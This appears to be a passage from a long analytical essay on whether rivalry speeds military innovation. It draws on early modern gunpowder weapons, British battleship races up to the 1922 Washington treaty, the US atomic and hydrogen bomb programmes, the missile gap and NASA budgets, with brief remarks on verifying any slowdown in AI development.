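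For warships, Hoffman uses physical quantities instead of prices. He divides the weight of shot that English warships could fire by a combined measure of their crews and tonnage, and finds that this ratio grew 0.4 percent a year from 1588 to 1680. The ratio leaves out speed, range and seaworthiness.

The individual estimates are shaky. The comparison with spades uses only seven prices for English muskets and ten for English artillery, and neither estimate for French muskets is statistically distinguishable from zero. For French artillery, Hoffman's use of prices per kilogram exaggerates the saving from the switch from bronze to cast iron in the 17th century. Cast iron cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram, but an iron cannon had to be heavier because it was more likely to burst.

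But prices also don't reflect large improvements in quality. Hoffman calculates that successful shots per French infantryman rose tenfold between 1600 and 1750, from 0.2 to 2 a minute. Soldiers fired more quickly and reliably, and the bayonet let armies replace pikemen with men carrying guns. On balance, the estimates for handguns are probably too low, and the general finding of unusually fast growth looks sound.

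Hoffman's European prices can't show that rivalry caused the growth. Western Europe was divided for the whole period, so there is no time under a single dominant state to compare it with. Hoffman also found too few Asian prices to calculate growth rates there. A few quotations from 1619 and 1630 suggest that muskets cost three to nine times as much in China as in France or England, relative to food, but one of the quotations may refer to a special weapon.

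### Safer guns and more destructive wars

Early cannons exploded so often that gunners always tested them before use, and a manuscript from about 1411 advises standing ten or twenty steps behind one. Making guns with less metal, as the Frankfurt metalworkers did, was therefore risky. Later improvements often made weapons safer and more effective. In the 18th century, French founders began boring cannons out of solid castings, which made them more accurate and reduced the number that failed testing. Cleaner ships and healthier food also cut disease in the English navy.

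Rulers had good reason to want all this, because an exploding cannon killed their own gunners, but they had much less reason to protect anyone else. Hoffman judges that war damage more than cancelled out the economic gain from the military's rising productivity. Rivalry thus coincided with better protection for the people who used the weapons and great harm to everyone around them.

### China at war and at peace

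China allows a comparison over time that Europe does not. The historian Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that China, like Europe, improved its weapons quickly in periods of intense warfare. According to Bookish Asia, he describes roughly 1550 to 1700 as an age of parity, when Chinese forces with guns defeated the Dutch and the Russians, although Europeans had better ships and fortresses. A long peace followed under the Qing dynasty. A research summary in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ways of War* describes it as apparently the least warlike period in China's history and attributes it to the dynasty's overwhelming dominance of the region. By the time Britain attacked in 1839, China's military institutions and technology had atrophied.

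China's peace is an example of Hoffman's unchallenged ruler, but its dates are uncertain. An academic *Book Review* dates it from 1760 to 1839, while The Worthy House's *The Gunpowder Age*, a blog review, dates it from about 1725 to 1850. The Worthy House also describes Andrade's main quantitative evidence, a chart of the number of conflicts per year in China and Europe from 1350 to 1920. The chart can date the peace, but not the slowdown in technology. Battles only place the slowdown between the 17th century, when China could beat European forces, and the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, when it could not. European armies were also improving quickly during that time, so China could have fallen far behind even if its own progress had continued at the old pace.

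Hoffman thinks China was behind by the late 17th century, if not earlier. His evidence is that military experts travelled from Europe to Asia and hardly ever the other way. Ming and Qing emperors had Jesuit missionaries help with their cannons. Chinese craftsmen did the casting, but the missionaries' books had better information on design and testing. If Hoffman is right, China fell behind before most of the long peace, so the peace can only have widened the gap. An army can win battles with slightly worse guns if it has more soldiers and is closer to home, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But the disagreement over dates makes it hard to say how much of the gap the peace explains.

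The evidence from after the peace is also ambiguous. China Research Center's *The Gunpowder Age* reports Andrade's view that China modernized its forces quickly in the violent century after the Opium War. Bookish Asia's reviewer finds the first reforms half-hearted and agrees with Andrade that one defeat was too small a shock, since the Qing did not yet fear for their existence. A review from Reed College points out that Japan later defeated China even though their technology was about equal. China seems to have acquired new weapons before it had a government that could use them well. Andrade accepts that bureaucracy and other causes mattered along with the frequency of war.

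If Andrade is right, the pace of military innovation in China depended more on war than on the number of Chinese states. The Ming and the Qing each ruled a unified empire, yet military technology advanced quickly in some periods of their rule and slowly in others. But the effects of war and political division are hard to separate completely, because some of the heaviest fighting came when several armies were competing to replace a collapsing dynasty.

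### Division without innovation, and innovation that stopped

Eighteenth-century India is the strongest counterexample to the idea that political division is enough to advance weapons technology. It had several competing states and frequent wars, yet the leading weapons and many of the military experts came from Europe. Hoffman mentions similar cases in 18th-century Southeast Asia and 19th-century Latin America. He also points out that French farmers sold in highly competitive markets for centuries with almost no growth in productivity.

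He replies that India failed the second condition. Its rulers fought, but raising taxes and centralizing their finances would have been too difficult politically, so they could not spend as much as European rulers did. India also did poorly on the third condition for a long time, because its wars often involved fast cavalry, and early guns were of little use against them. European officers and lighter field artillery changed that only in the late 18th century.

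The reply is plausible but nearly circular. Nobody can directly observe how politically difficult it was for rulers to raise money, so Hoffman infers it mainly from how much tax they collected. Any divided region with poor weapons and low taxes will then seem to confirm the theory. When comparing Europe with China, he admits that low taxes might instead reflect a less valuable prize or a different kind of enemy. The reply would be stronger with separate evidence of political resistance, such as tax revolts or local elites who kept the revenue.

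Japan fits the theory better. Its armies discovered volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about 20 years before Europeans did. Then the Tokugawa shoguns defeated all their rivals, and by the late 17th century Japan lagged behind Europe. Progress slowed after the rivals were gone, as expected, but peace and unification came together, so the case can't show which of them caused the slowdown.

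One advantage of having many rivals may be that the contest lasts much longer, even if the larger number does little to speed it up in any given decade. A single decisive victory can end a contest between two rivals, but the winner of a war among many still faces the others.

### Why China was unified and Europe was not

The economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng explain the difference mainly by the direction of outside threats. In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), they argue that China faced one very severe threat, from steppe nomads to the north, and that a single large state could concentrate its resources against them. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions. An empire ruled from one centre would have struggled to defend every front, so several smaller states were more likely to survive.

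The threat from steppe nomads could explain both China's unity and its slower progress with guns. Early firearms were of little use against mounted nomads, so Chinese rulers had good reason to spend on horse archers, whose technology was more than two thousand years old and had little room left for improvement. A divided China facing the same nomads might have neglected guns too.

Europe's small states raise a similar problem. Short distances made it easier for representative assemblies to meet, and those assemblies helped governments tax and borrow. Short distances also helped gunsmiths and new designs move between countries. Small size could therefore have sped up innovation through better public finance and easier copying, even if fear of rivals added little. According to H-France's review of his book, Hoffman traces the tournament itself to western Europe's distinctive political history,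 so he does not treat division as something that arose on its own.

The gunpowder evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Closely matched rulers improved weapons quickly when they had money, a fairly new technology and easy access to each other's ideas. Where some of these conditions were missing, division led to wars without much innovation.

The effect also built up slowly. If weapons productivity grows 0.6 percent a year among rivals and 0.1 percent under a dominant power, the rivals are only about 13 percent ahead after 25 years, a gap a general might not notice. They are about 65 percent ahead after a century, and about four and a half times as productive after three centuries. A new technology can improve much faster, as handguns did in Frankfurt within a generation, but an unchallenged empire with mature weapons could stop improving them for decades before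 anyone noticed.

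## Battleships from British dominance to the 1922 treaty

Battleships allow a comparison between progress under a dominant leader and progress among close rivals, which Hoffman could not make for Europe's gunpowder weapons. Britain had by far the strongest navy for most of the 19th century, but its lead shrank in the 1890s. It raced Germany until 1914, and in 1922 it agreed with four other powers to stop most battleship building.

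### Waiting until a rival moved

In 1858 Sir Baldwin Walker, the Surveyor of the Navy, set out the Royal Navy's policy on new kinds of warship. He wrote that Britain already had a very large fleet, so it had no interest in a costly new class of ship "until such a course is forced upon her" by foreign navies. In *The Great Race*, Breemer (2011) describes France as the usual innovator of the period and Britain as the "quick follower".

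Walker wrote his statement, now famous as a case for waiting, to argue that Britain should wait no longer. He wrote that France had begun building fast frigates with thick metal plates on their sides, and that Britain had to do the same "without a moment's delay". He had earlier played down the French ship as an experiment that would probably be unstable in heavy seas. His advice was confidential. In March 1859, according to Hansard, the minister for the navy refused to give Parliament Walker's 1858 letters, although he had read out extracts.

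France had good reason to adopt new naval technology before Britain did. In the 1820s the French artillery officer Henri-Joseph Paixhans argued that Britain would always win a race to build more ships, so France should change the weapons instead. The French fleet adopted his shell-firing guns in 1837, and the British followed in 1839. France then launched the first battleship designed mainly for steam in 1850, and Britain hurried to finish one of its own.

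The armoured frigate that alarmed Walker was Gloire. According to Sondhaus, in *Ironclad Revolution*, her designer completed the plans in November 1857 and work began in March 1858. Britain responded with HMS Warrior. According to Navypedia, work on Warrior began on 25 May 1859, and she was launched on 29 December 1860 and completed on 24 October 1861. Britain started 14 months after France, launched 13 months after, and finished its ship more than a year after Gloire's sea trials. The Admiralty had expected Warrior in April 1860, then July, then September. But she was nearly twice Gloire's size and more heavily armed, and her hull was entirely iron, while Gloire's was wood under iron plates.

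Andrew Lambert, in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, finds that the Admiralty had a design for a wooden-hulled armoured frigate by March 1858. The Admiralty let France take the lead because British shipyards could build more ships if they had to. Britain's dominance delayed the introduction of armoured ships more than it delayed knowledge of how to build them.

Lambert regards the French challenge as the most serious threat to British security between Waterloo and the First World War, but he does not think France was preparing for war. Napoleon III wanted a fleet that would frighten Britain into supporting his plans for Europe. Many people in Britain feared an invasion, and Lord Palmerston, prime minister from 1859, encouraged their alarm to raise money for defences. The armoured ships did not worry him much, because he was sure that Britain would answer them. In December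 1861 Napoleon gave up the power to raise extra money without the legislature's approval, and French building slowed. The armoured ships France had ordered in 1860 took until 1865–67 to complete.

### Design after the French challenge

British design did not slow down after 1861, which suggests that fear of France was not the main cause of change. Guns moved from long rows along the sides into a few heavily protected positions. Armour made up about 10 percent of Warrior's weight but 30 percent or more of a large warship's by the late 1870s.

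Breemer thinks that technical opportunity drove these changes more than naval strategy did. Bigger guns made thicker armour necessary, which in turn required bigger guns, and a navy could discover both needs on its own firing range. However, he treats the Anglo-French contest as lasting about three decades, while Lambert thinks the serious challenge ended in 1861. If Breemer is right about the dates, France still deserves some credit for the later changes.

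The worst accident of the period also came after the French challenge had faded, which shows that new technology can be dangerous even without a close rival to speed up its development. HMS Captain combined heavy revolving gun turrets with a full set of masts and sails. She was about 800 tons heavier than planned, so her deck sat about two feet too close to the water. She capsized in a storm in September 1870, killing her designer and nearly 500 others. Breemer points out that designers of the time had few scientific principles to guide them and had learned little about judging the weight of iron from building in wood.

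### The margin shrinks

Britain tried to keep its lead through the two-power standard, which required a fleet equal to the next two navies combined. The standard is usually dated to 1889, when the Naval Defence Act paid for ten battleships, but Lambert traces the practice back to 1817. Ministers hoped such a large programme would discourage France and Russia from building, but both built more, and Germany, Japan and the United States began building modern battle fleets of their own. In 1883 Britain had 38 battleships and all other navies together had 40. By 1897 Britain had 62 and the others had 96.

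The table covers six British designs. Displacement is the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Costs are approximate and not adjusted for inflation; World War 1 Naval Combat's *Dreadnought Class Battleship* lists £1,785,683 for Dreadnought.

| Design | First ship begun | Displacement (tons) | Main guns | Speed (knots) | Cost per ship | Ships laid down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
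| Warrior | 1859 | 9,100 | 68-pounders (8-inch) | 14 | £0.4 million | 2 |
| Royal Sovereign | 1889 | 14,200 | four 13.5-inch | 16.5 | £0.9 million | 7 |
| King Edward VII | 1902 | 16,400 | four 12-inch | 18.5 | £1.5 million | 8 |
| Dreadnought | 1905 | 18,100 | ten 12-inch | 21 | £1.8 million | 1 |
| Orion | 1909 | 22,200 | ten 13.5-inch | 21 | £1.9 million | 4 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 1912 | 27,500 | eight 15-inch | 24 | £2.5–3 million | 5 |

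Battleship design advanced faster from 1905, and it sped up more than building did. Displacement grew by about 170 tons a year between 1889 and 1902, and by about 1,340 tons a year between 1905 and 1912, nearly eight times as fast. The weight of heavy shell a ship could fire to one side at once rose from 6,800 pounds in Dreadnought to about 15,400 in Queen Elizabeth. Britain began about three battleships a year from 1889 to 1904 and between three and four a year in the following decade. Including battlecruisers, which were fast ships with battleship guns and thinner armour, it began between four and five a year in that decade.

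The table understates how fast battleships improved in the 1890s because it leaves out armour. By the end of that decade, new steel could be about half as thick as the Royal Sovereigns' armour and still stop the same shell.

### Why Britain launched Dreadnought itself

Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head) in October 1904, broke Walker's rule with HMS Dreadnought. The ship carried ten of the largest guns instead of four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than earlier battleships. It made every older battleship look obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Contemporaries and later historians criticized Fisher for throwing away that advantage, as 1914-1918-online notes.

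One defence of building Dreadnought is that another navy was about to build a similar ship. According to Navy General Board, a main armament of guns all the same size was not a new idea, even in Britain. The US Congress approved two such ships in March 1905, and in May Japan began a battleship designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns. But Walker's rule was meant for this situation. A battleship commonly took about three years to build, and Britain finished Dreadnought 14 months after laying her down, so it could probably have let another navy go first and still overtaken it.

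Historians disagree about what Fisher wanted. Arthur Marder, whose account dominated the subject for decades, thought Fisher was preparing the navy to contain Germany. From the late 1970s, revisionists such as Jon Sumida argued that Fisher was worried about money and about France and Russia. In their view, he hoped to stop building battleships, defend the British coast with small torpedo craft and protect the empire with battlecruisers.

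The navy's budget for 1905–06 gives the revisionists some support. According to Ross in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, the navy asked for one battleship and four of the new cruisers, and later dropped one of the cruisers. Ross thinks Fisher built Dreadnought to demonstrate technology meant for ships that would replace battleships. Navy General Board adds that Fisher named cost effectiveness as Dreadnought's main advantage in a policy summary of January 1907.

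Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, reject both accounts. They argue that Fisher adjusted his message to his audience, so historians should give more weight to what the navy did than to what he said he might do. Many of his reforms continued earlier ones, and large armoured ships remained central to British defence. Their argument seems right about the navy as a whole, which went on to order many more battleships than battlecruisers, but it explains less well why Fisher asked for so many cruisers in his first year.

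The timing is a problem for the claim that close rivals speed up invention. When the Admiralty settled the design in early 1905, Britain had recently resolved its main colonial disputes with France, Russia had lost its Pacific fleet to Japan, and the German fleet was still much smaller than Britain's. Britain thus made its boldest change when its position was unusually safe. Marder's account can still fit the claim if Fisher feared Germany as a future rival. If the revisionists are right, a tight budget prompted the change that people usually attribute to a rival.

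### The race with Germany

Germany began no new battleships for nearly two years while it worked out a response. It resumed in July 1907 and decided in 1908 to begin four large ships a year. The Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building even faster, and told Parliament in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts (the new battleships and battlecruisers) by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight in a single year, twice what the government had first planned. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

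Germany was a close rival in design and a serious one in numbers, but Britain ordered the eight ships partly because it overestimated German strength. The scare still sped up building. By then Britain had stopped comparing itself with two other navies and was aiming for 60 percent more dreadnoughts than Germany. At the outbreak of war, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, according to 1914-1918-online, while Germany had fewer than 20.

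These years look like good evidence that a close rival speeds up design, although turbines and better methods of aiming also made larger ships and longer ranges worthwhile, so some of the growth would have come without Germany. It is harder to tell whether a third or fourth rival adds anything. France and Russia together had challenged Britain in the 1890s, yet ship size grew slowly. After 1905 Britain judged its needs mainly against Germany, but American and Japanese ships with 14-inch guns were probably one reason it moved to 15-inch guns.

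### Three explosions at Jutland

On 31 May 1916 the British and German fleets met off Jutland, in Denmark. Three British battlecruisers, Indefatigable, Queen Mary and Invincible, blew up, killing about 3,300 men and leaving fewer than thirty survivors. In each ship, fire almost certainly reached a magazine, a store of explosive charges low in the hull.

A hoist carried charges from the magazine up to the guns. To stop a turret fire from spreading down the hoist, crews were supposed to keep the magazine doors shut and leave few charges outside them. Many battlecruiser crews left the doors open and stacked charges nearby so that they could fire without delay. Pressure to fire quickly had grown after the battle of Dogger Bank in January 1915, when most of a German squadron escaped. The battlecruisers also had little room for target practice near their Scottish base, and rapid fire seemed to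 make up for poor aim.

The best evidence against these habits comes from the flagship, Lion. Her chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had found the same practices when he joined in 1915 and stopped them. By his own account, a trained crew could still supply the guns fast enough. At Jutland a shell burst in one of Lion's turrets, and fire later flashed down and killed the men below. The ship survived because the crew had shut the magazine doors and flooded the magazine.

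Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, blamed thin armour. Fisher had put speed and firepower first, and the designers saved weight on armour. Indefatigable and Invincible had about 6 inches of side armour and Queen Mary had 9, while the German battlecruisers they faced had 10 to 12. At long range, shells also fell steeply onto decks that were only an inch or two thick in places.

The explanations overlap because armour affects whether a shell gets into a turret, and the handling of charges affects whether the fire then reaches the magazine. German shells also pierced turrets on ships that did not explode, and British shells burned out whole turrets on the German ships Seydlitz and Derfflinger without sinking either. This suggests that armour was the smaller part of the problem. But handling may not fully explain the difference, since German charges were better protected by metal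 cases and their propellant was less likely to explode. The British navy afterwards improved both its handling rules and the armour over its magazines.

Historians also disagree about how far rapid fire was official policy. Sumida argues that in 1912 the navy secretly adopted a plan to win with a burst of rapid fire at medium range. Seligmann and Morgan-Owen introduce work by Stephen McLaughlin and John Brooks that suggests otherwise, since the navy was building ships and holding exercises for long-range battle. If Sumida is right, the open doors served the navy's main plan; otherwise they look more like a bad habit among crews who wanted to shoot faster.

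Either way, the navy gave up protection to gain an advantage over Germany in speed or rate of fire. In the gunpowder wars Hoffman describes, by contrast, guns became safer for their crews. But testing exposed cannons that exploded, while an open magazine door did no harm until an enemy shell hit the turret above it. Competition over safety seems to work much better for dangers that people can see before the contest begins.

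### Five navies agree to stop

In 1861 John Bright, a member of Parliament, urged an arms limitation treaty with France, but Palmerston refused anything that would "shackle the free action and discretion of England". Britain's talks with Germany failed in 1912. But on 6 February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that halted most battleship building.

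They were stopping a new race. The United States had 16 battleships and battlecruisers under construction, Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain had ordered battlecruisers of about 48,000 tons each, roughly 20,000 tons more than Queen Elizabeth nine years before. Here designs did grow rapidly while there were three strong rivals, although the rivals were also applying lessons from the war.

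The treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the five powers agreed not to start building any for ten years, and in 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the halt to the end of 1936.

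Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American total but accepted 60 percent in return for a promise by Britain and the United States not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew it would accept the lower figure. The other governments also knew that the United States could afford to outbuild them. These American advantages help to explain why five powers reached an agreement when two had not, and they make the treaty a poor example of agreement among equals.

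The battleship had also become easier to give up. Breemer counts 34 battleships and battlecruisers of all nations sunk in the war, only four of them by the guns of similar ships. Mines and torpedoes sank most of the rest.

The treaty was easier to verify than most arms agreements, and far easier than any joint slowdown by AI companies would be. A battleship took years to build in one of a few shipyards, and nobody could hide it. Foreign officers could count the guns and estimate the size of the hull, but weight was harder to check. When the damaged Italian cruiser Gorizia docked at Gibraltar in 1936, the British found that she was well over the treaty's weight limit for cruisers.

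Navies put their effort into the ships the treaty allowed. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, so all five navies began building cruisers close to the maximum. A conference in Geneva failed to cap the totals in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on limits only in 1930. By pausing battleship construction, the treaty also helped speed up the development of aircraft carriers, which would later replace battleships. It capped total carrier tonnage well above what any navy then had and let navies convert some large hulls that they would otherwise have had to scrap. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga began as battlecruisers, as did Japan's Akagi, while Kaga began as a battleship.

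Part of the pressure on the agreement came from Germany, which had not signed it. Germany was under separate limits from the 1919 peace treaty, and in 1929 it began building a small, fast armoured ship with 11-inch guns. France responded by using part of its allowance to build a larger ship, and Italy then began two battleships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the agreement. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and Britain started work on two new battleships the next day.

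## Nuclear weapons and the Moon landing

The American nuclear and space programmes show how one country behaved with an imagined rival, with no rival and with one real rival. Britain always had a foreign fleet to compare itself with in the naval races. The United States, by contrast, first raced against a German bomb project that barely existed, then had no nuclear competitor from 1945 to 1949.

### The race against Germany

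Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and according to the Nuclear Museum, many people believed that Germany might be up to two years ahead in developing a weapon. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from studying whether a bomb was possible to building one. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work, but he assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones. The alarm also helped his case for a faster American programme.

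German scientists understood that a bomb might be possible, but in 1942 Germany decided that building one would take more effort than it could manage and that any other country was unlikely to succeed either. The United States hurried because it wrongly believed that Germany was racing to build a bomb, while Germany didn't hurry because it didn't know about the American project. Germany also had fewer resources to spare, and might have failed even if it had known.

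It is also hard to separate the effect of American scientists' fear of a German bomb from the effect of their growing confidence that a bomb would work, because the two rose together. A weapon that might be ready before the end of the war was worth building whether or not Germany had one.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained that it was wrong. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one. In November the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, found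 documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and lagged far behind in reactor research. This was eight months before the first American test, as he later pointed out in a passage reproduced in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The work did not slow down once Germany was out of the race, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, then left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Groves could always point to the remaining uncertainty about the German program. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and the project's purpose had gradually changed from deterring a German bomb to using an American one. By late 1944 the government had already paid for most of the huge plants that made the explosive material, so stopping would have saved little compared with what a bomb might achieve. Fear of a rival helped start the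 project at full scale, but other reasons were enough to keep it going.

### Four years without a nuclear rival

The US nuclear stockpile grew slowly at first, as people expect when a leader is unchallenged, but this slow period ended before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The figures below are from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

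| Year | American stockpile | Weapons built | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 284 | 35 |
| 1952 | 841 | 644 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 345 | 73 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 806 | 2,880 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 2,232 | 17,546 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 7,178 | 20,491 |

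In April 1947 the US stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled, according to a history archived by the human rights group ICAAD. Many scientists had gone back to universities, and the United States built only four weapons that year. It built more than ten times as many in 1948 and nearly tripled that number in 1949.

The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 came too late to explain this. Norris, Cochran and Arkin report that the first mass-produced bomb entered production in March 1949. Los Alamos had begun engineering a lighter bomb for battlefield use in May 1948. American officials also did not expect a Soviet bomb soon. Houghton finds that intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders generally agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953.

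Two other events probably did more. Tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948 proved designs that allowed more bombs to be made from the same amount of plutonium and uranium, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin began that June. The Soviet Union had no bomb, but it had a much larger army in Europe. A country can therefore feel threatened enough to hurry even when it has no rival in a technology.

Production shows no sudden jump just after the Soviet test either. It slightly more than doubled in 1950, a smaller proportional increase than in either of the previous two years. But plants take years to build, so a decision made in late 1949 would have affected production mainly from about 1952.

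### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test had a much more visible effect on the decision to pursue a hydrogen bomb, which can get most of its power from fusing light atoms rather than splitting heavy ones. Los Alamos had worked on the idea during the war, but the effort stayed small while the United States had a nuclear monopoly. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that President Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, weeks after the Soviet test, which suggests that nobody had thought it urgent enough to bring to him earlier.

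The physicist Edward Teller then pressed for a bomb equal to 16 million tons of TNT, some 800 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, told Truman that such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949). The commission's scientific advisers opposed the bomb. In an addendum quoted by the Nuclear Museum, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called it a weapon that was in practical effect "almost one of genocide".

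The critics also predicted an arms race. According to Encyclopedia.com's *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the military chiefs replied that the Soviet Union would not hesitate to build the hydrogen bomb, so the United States should build it first. Truman sided with the chiefs on 31 January 1950.

Truman's decision brought in more people and money, but nobody yet knew how to make the bomb work. Calculations in 1950 suggested that Teller's original design would fail. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked workable, and progress was fast from then on. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, the acting secretary of defence, Foster, later asked for a fresh look at the whole effort because of significant recent developments. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952, about 20 months after the breakthrough.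 The Soviet Union tested a smaller device that used some fusion in August 1953, and a full hydrogen bomb on 22 November 1955, the date given in JFK+50's *Truman Authorizes H-Bomb* (2020).

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, is the other main explanation for the faster pace. American military spending more than tripled by 1953, and the government ordered new reactors and uranium plants. The Soviet test probably explains why Truman made his decision when he did, the war explains much of the funding, and the breakthrough explains why the bomb was ready in 1952 rather than years later. Without a Soviet bomb, the United States might well have left the idea with a small team, and the breakthrough could have come later.

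New physics also changed the arsenal far more than faster production did. Between 1952 and 1957, the number of American weapons grew less than sevenfold, while their total explosive power grew about 350-fold.

The new weapons were dangerous to test. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over the Pacific with about two and a half times the expected power, because its designers had misjudged how part of the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew. A slower programme might have made the same mistake, but it would have had more time to move people away.

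### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a bomb to another continent. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

American intelligence repeatedly lowered its estimates of Soviet ICBM strength, according to an internal CIA history by Howard Stoertz (1970). In December 1957 it thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In February 1960 it expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 it estimated that only 10 to 25 were then in place, and it later lowered that figure too. Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the mid-1961 figure at about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

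The Soviet Union actually had very few ICBMs. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* counts two deployed by the end of 1960, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* counts only four at the time of the controversy. The United States had its first ICBM ready in September 1959, some months before the Soviet Union did, and never had fewer than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

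Stoertz blames poor evidence and the shock of Sputnik. Analysts could not search most of Soviet territory, and they decided not to treat the lack of firm evidence as a sign that there were few or no missiles. Groves had reasoned the same way about Germany. The analysts also missed a Soviet decision, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of the first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

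Some Americans also benefited from the error. The Air Force, which wanted missiles and bombers of its own, consistently gave the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed gap. A similar mix of secrecy and self-interest could distort American beliefs about China's progress in AI.

In March 1961, while the estimates were still far too high, Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961) asked Congress to speed up production of both main types of new missile. The United States would start ten Polaris missile submarines a year instead of five, and it would double its capacity to produce the Minuteman, a missile fired from underground silos. Time's *The Defense Bill* reported that the submarine plan would cost $1.8 billion and put 29 submarines to sea by 1964 instead of 1967. A budget review by Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary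 of defence, proposed about $2 billion in new spending authority, just over half of it for strategic forces and air defence.

McNamara's review, in the State Department archive, argues that the United States needed forces able to survive a surprise attack, and that most of its bombers sat unprotected on about 60 bases. Neither he nor Kennedy justified the increase by counting missiles. The bombers' vulnerability would have been a fair worry even with an accurate count of Soviet missiles, but the count affected its urgency. A Soviet force of 150 missiles might have destroyed most of those bases at once, while four missiles could not have come close. The mistaken belief probably explains some, but not all, of the speed of the build-up.

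The correction in September 1961 did not reverse the build-up. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) told newspaper editors that the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 41 Polaris submarines, and he defended planning for a "worst plausible case". The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* includes a recording of him privately telling Kennedy that the missile gap was a myth that did great harm. The Soviet force was also becoming a real rival. An estimate published by the State Department put it at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963.

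Wohlstetter (1974) warns against generalizing from this episode. He argues that American intelligence afterwards underestimated Soviet missile numbers for far longer than it had overestimated them, and that American strategic budgets fell from their high level of 1956–61. The fall in budgets counts against the idea that a closer rival always means more effort, since the Soviet arsenal was catching up in those years. But much of the American force was new by then, and maintaining missiles costs less than developing them.

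### Paying for the Moon

NASA's budget shows the effect of a rival more directly than the nuclear figures do, because putting people on the Moon had little military use. The table gives NASA's share of all federal spending. The 1957 figure is for NASA's much smaller predecessor and predates Sputnik, because fiscal years then ended on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|
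| 1957 | about 0.1% |
| 1959 | 0.2% |
| 1961 | 0.9% |
| 1964 | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 4.4% |
| 1969 | 2.3% |
| 1970 | 1.9% |
| 1975 | 1.0% |

President Eisenhower was sceptical of a space race but still proposed a "virtual doubling" of spending on NASA's projects in a budget message archived by the American Presidency Project. A larger increase followed Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, the first human spaceflight. Six weeks after the flight, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade.

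The Soviet government did not formally approve its own landing programme until August 1964. For the first three years, therefore, the United States had a rival in spaceflight, but not yet one committed to landing on the Moon. NASA's share of spending grew fastest in those years. In September 1963 Kennedy suggested a joint expedition, but it never happened.

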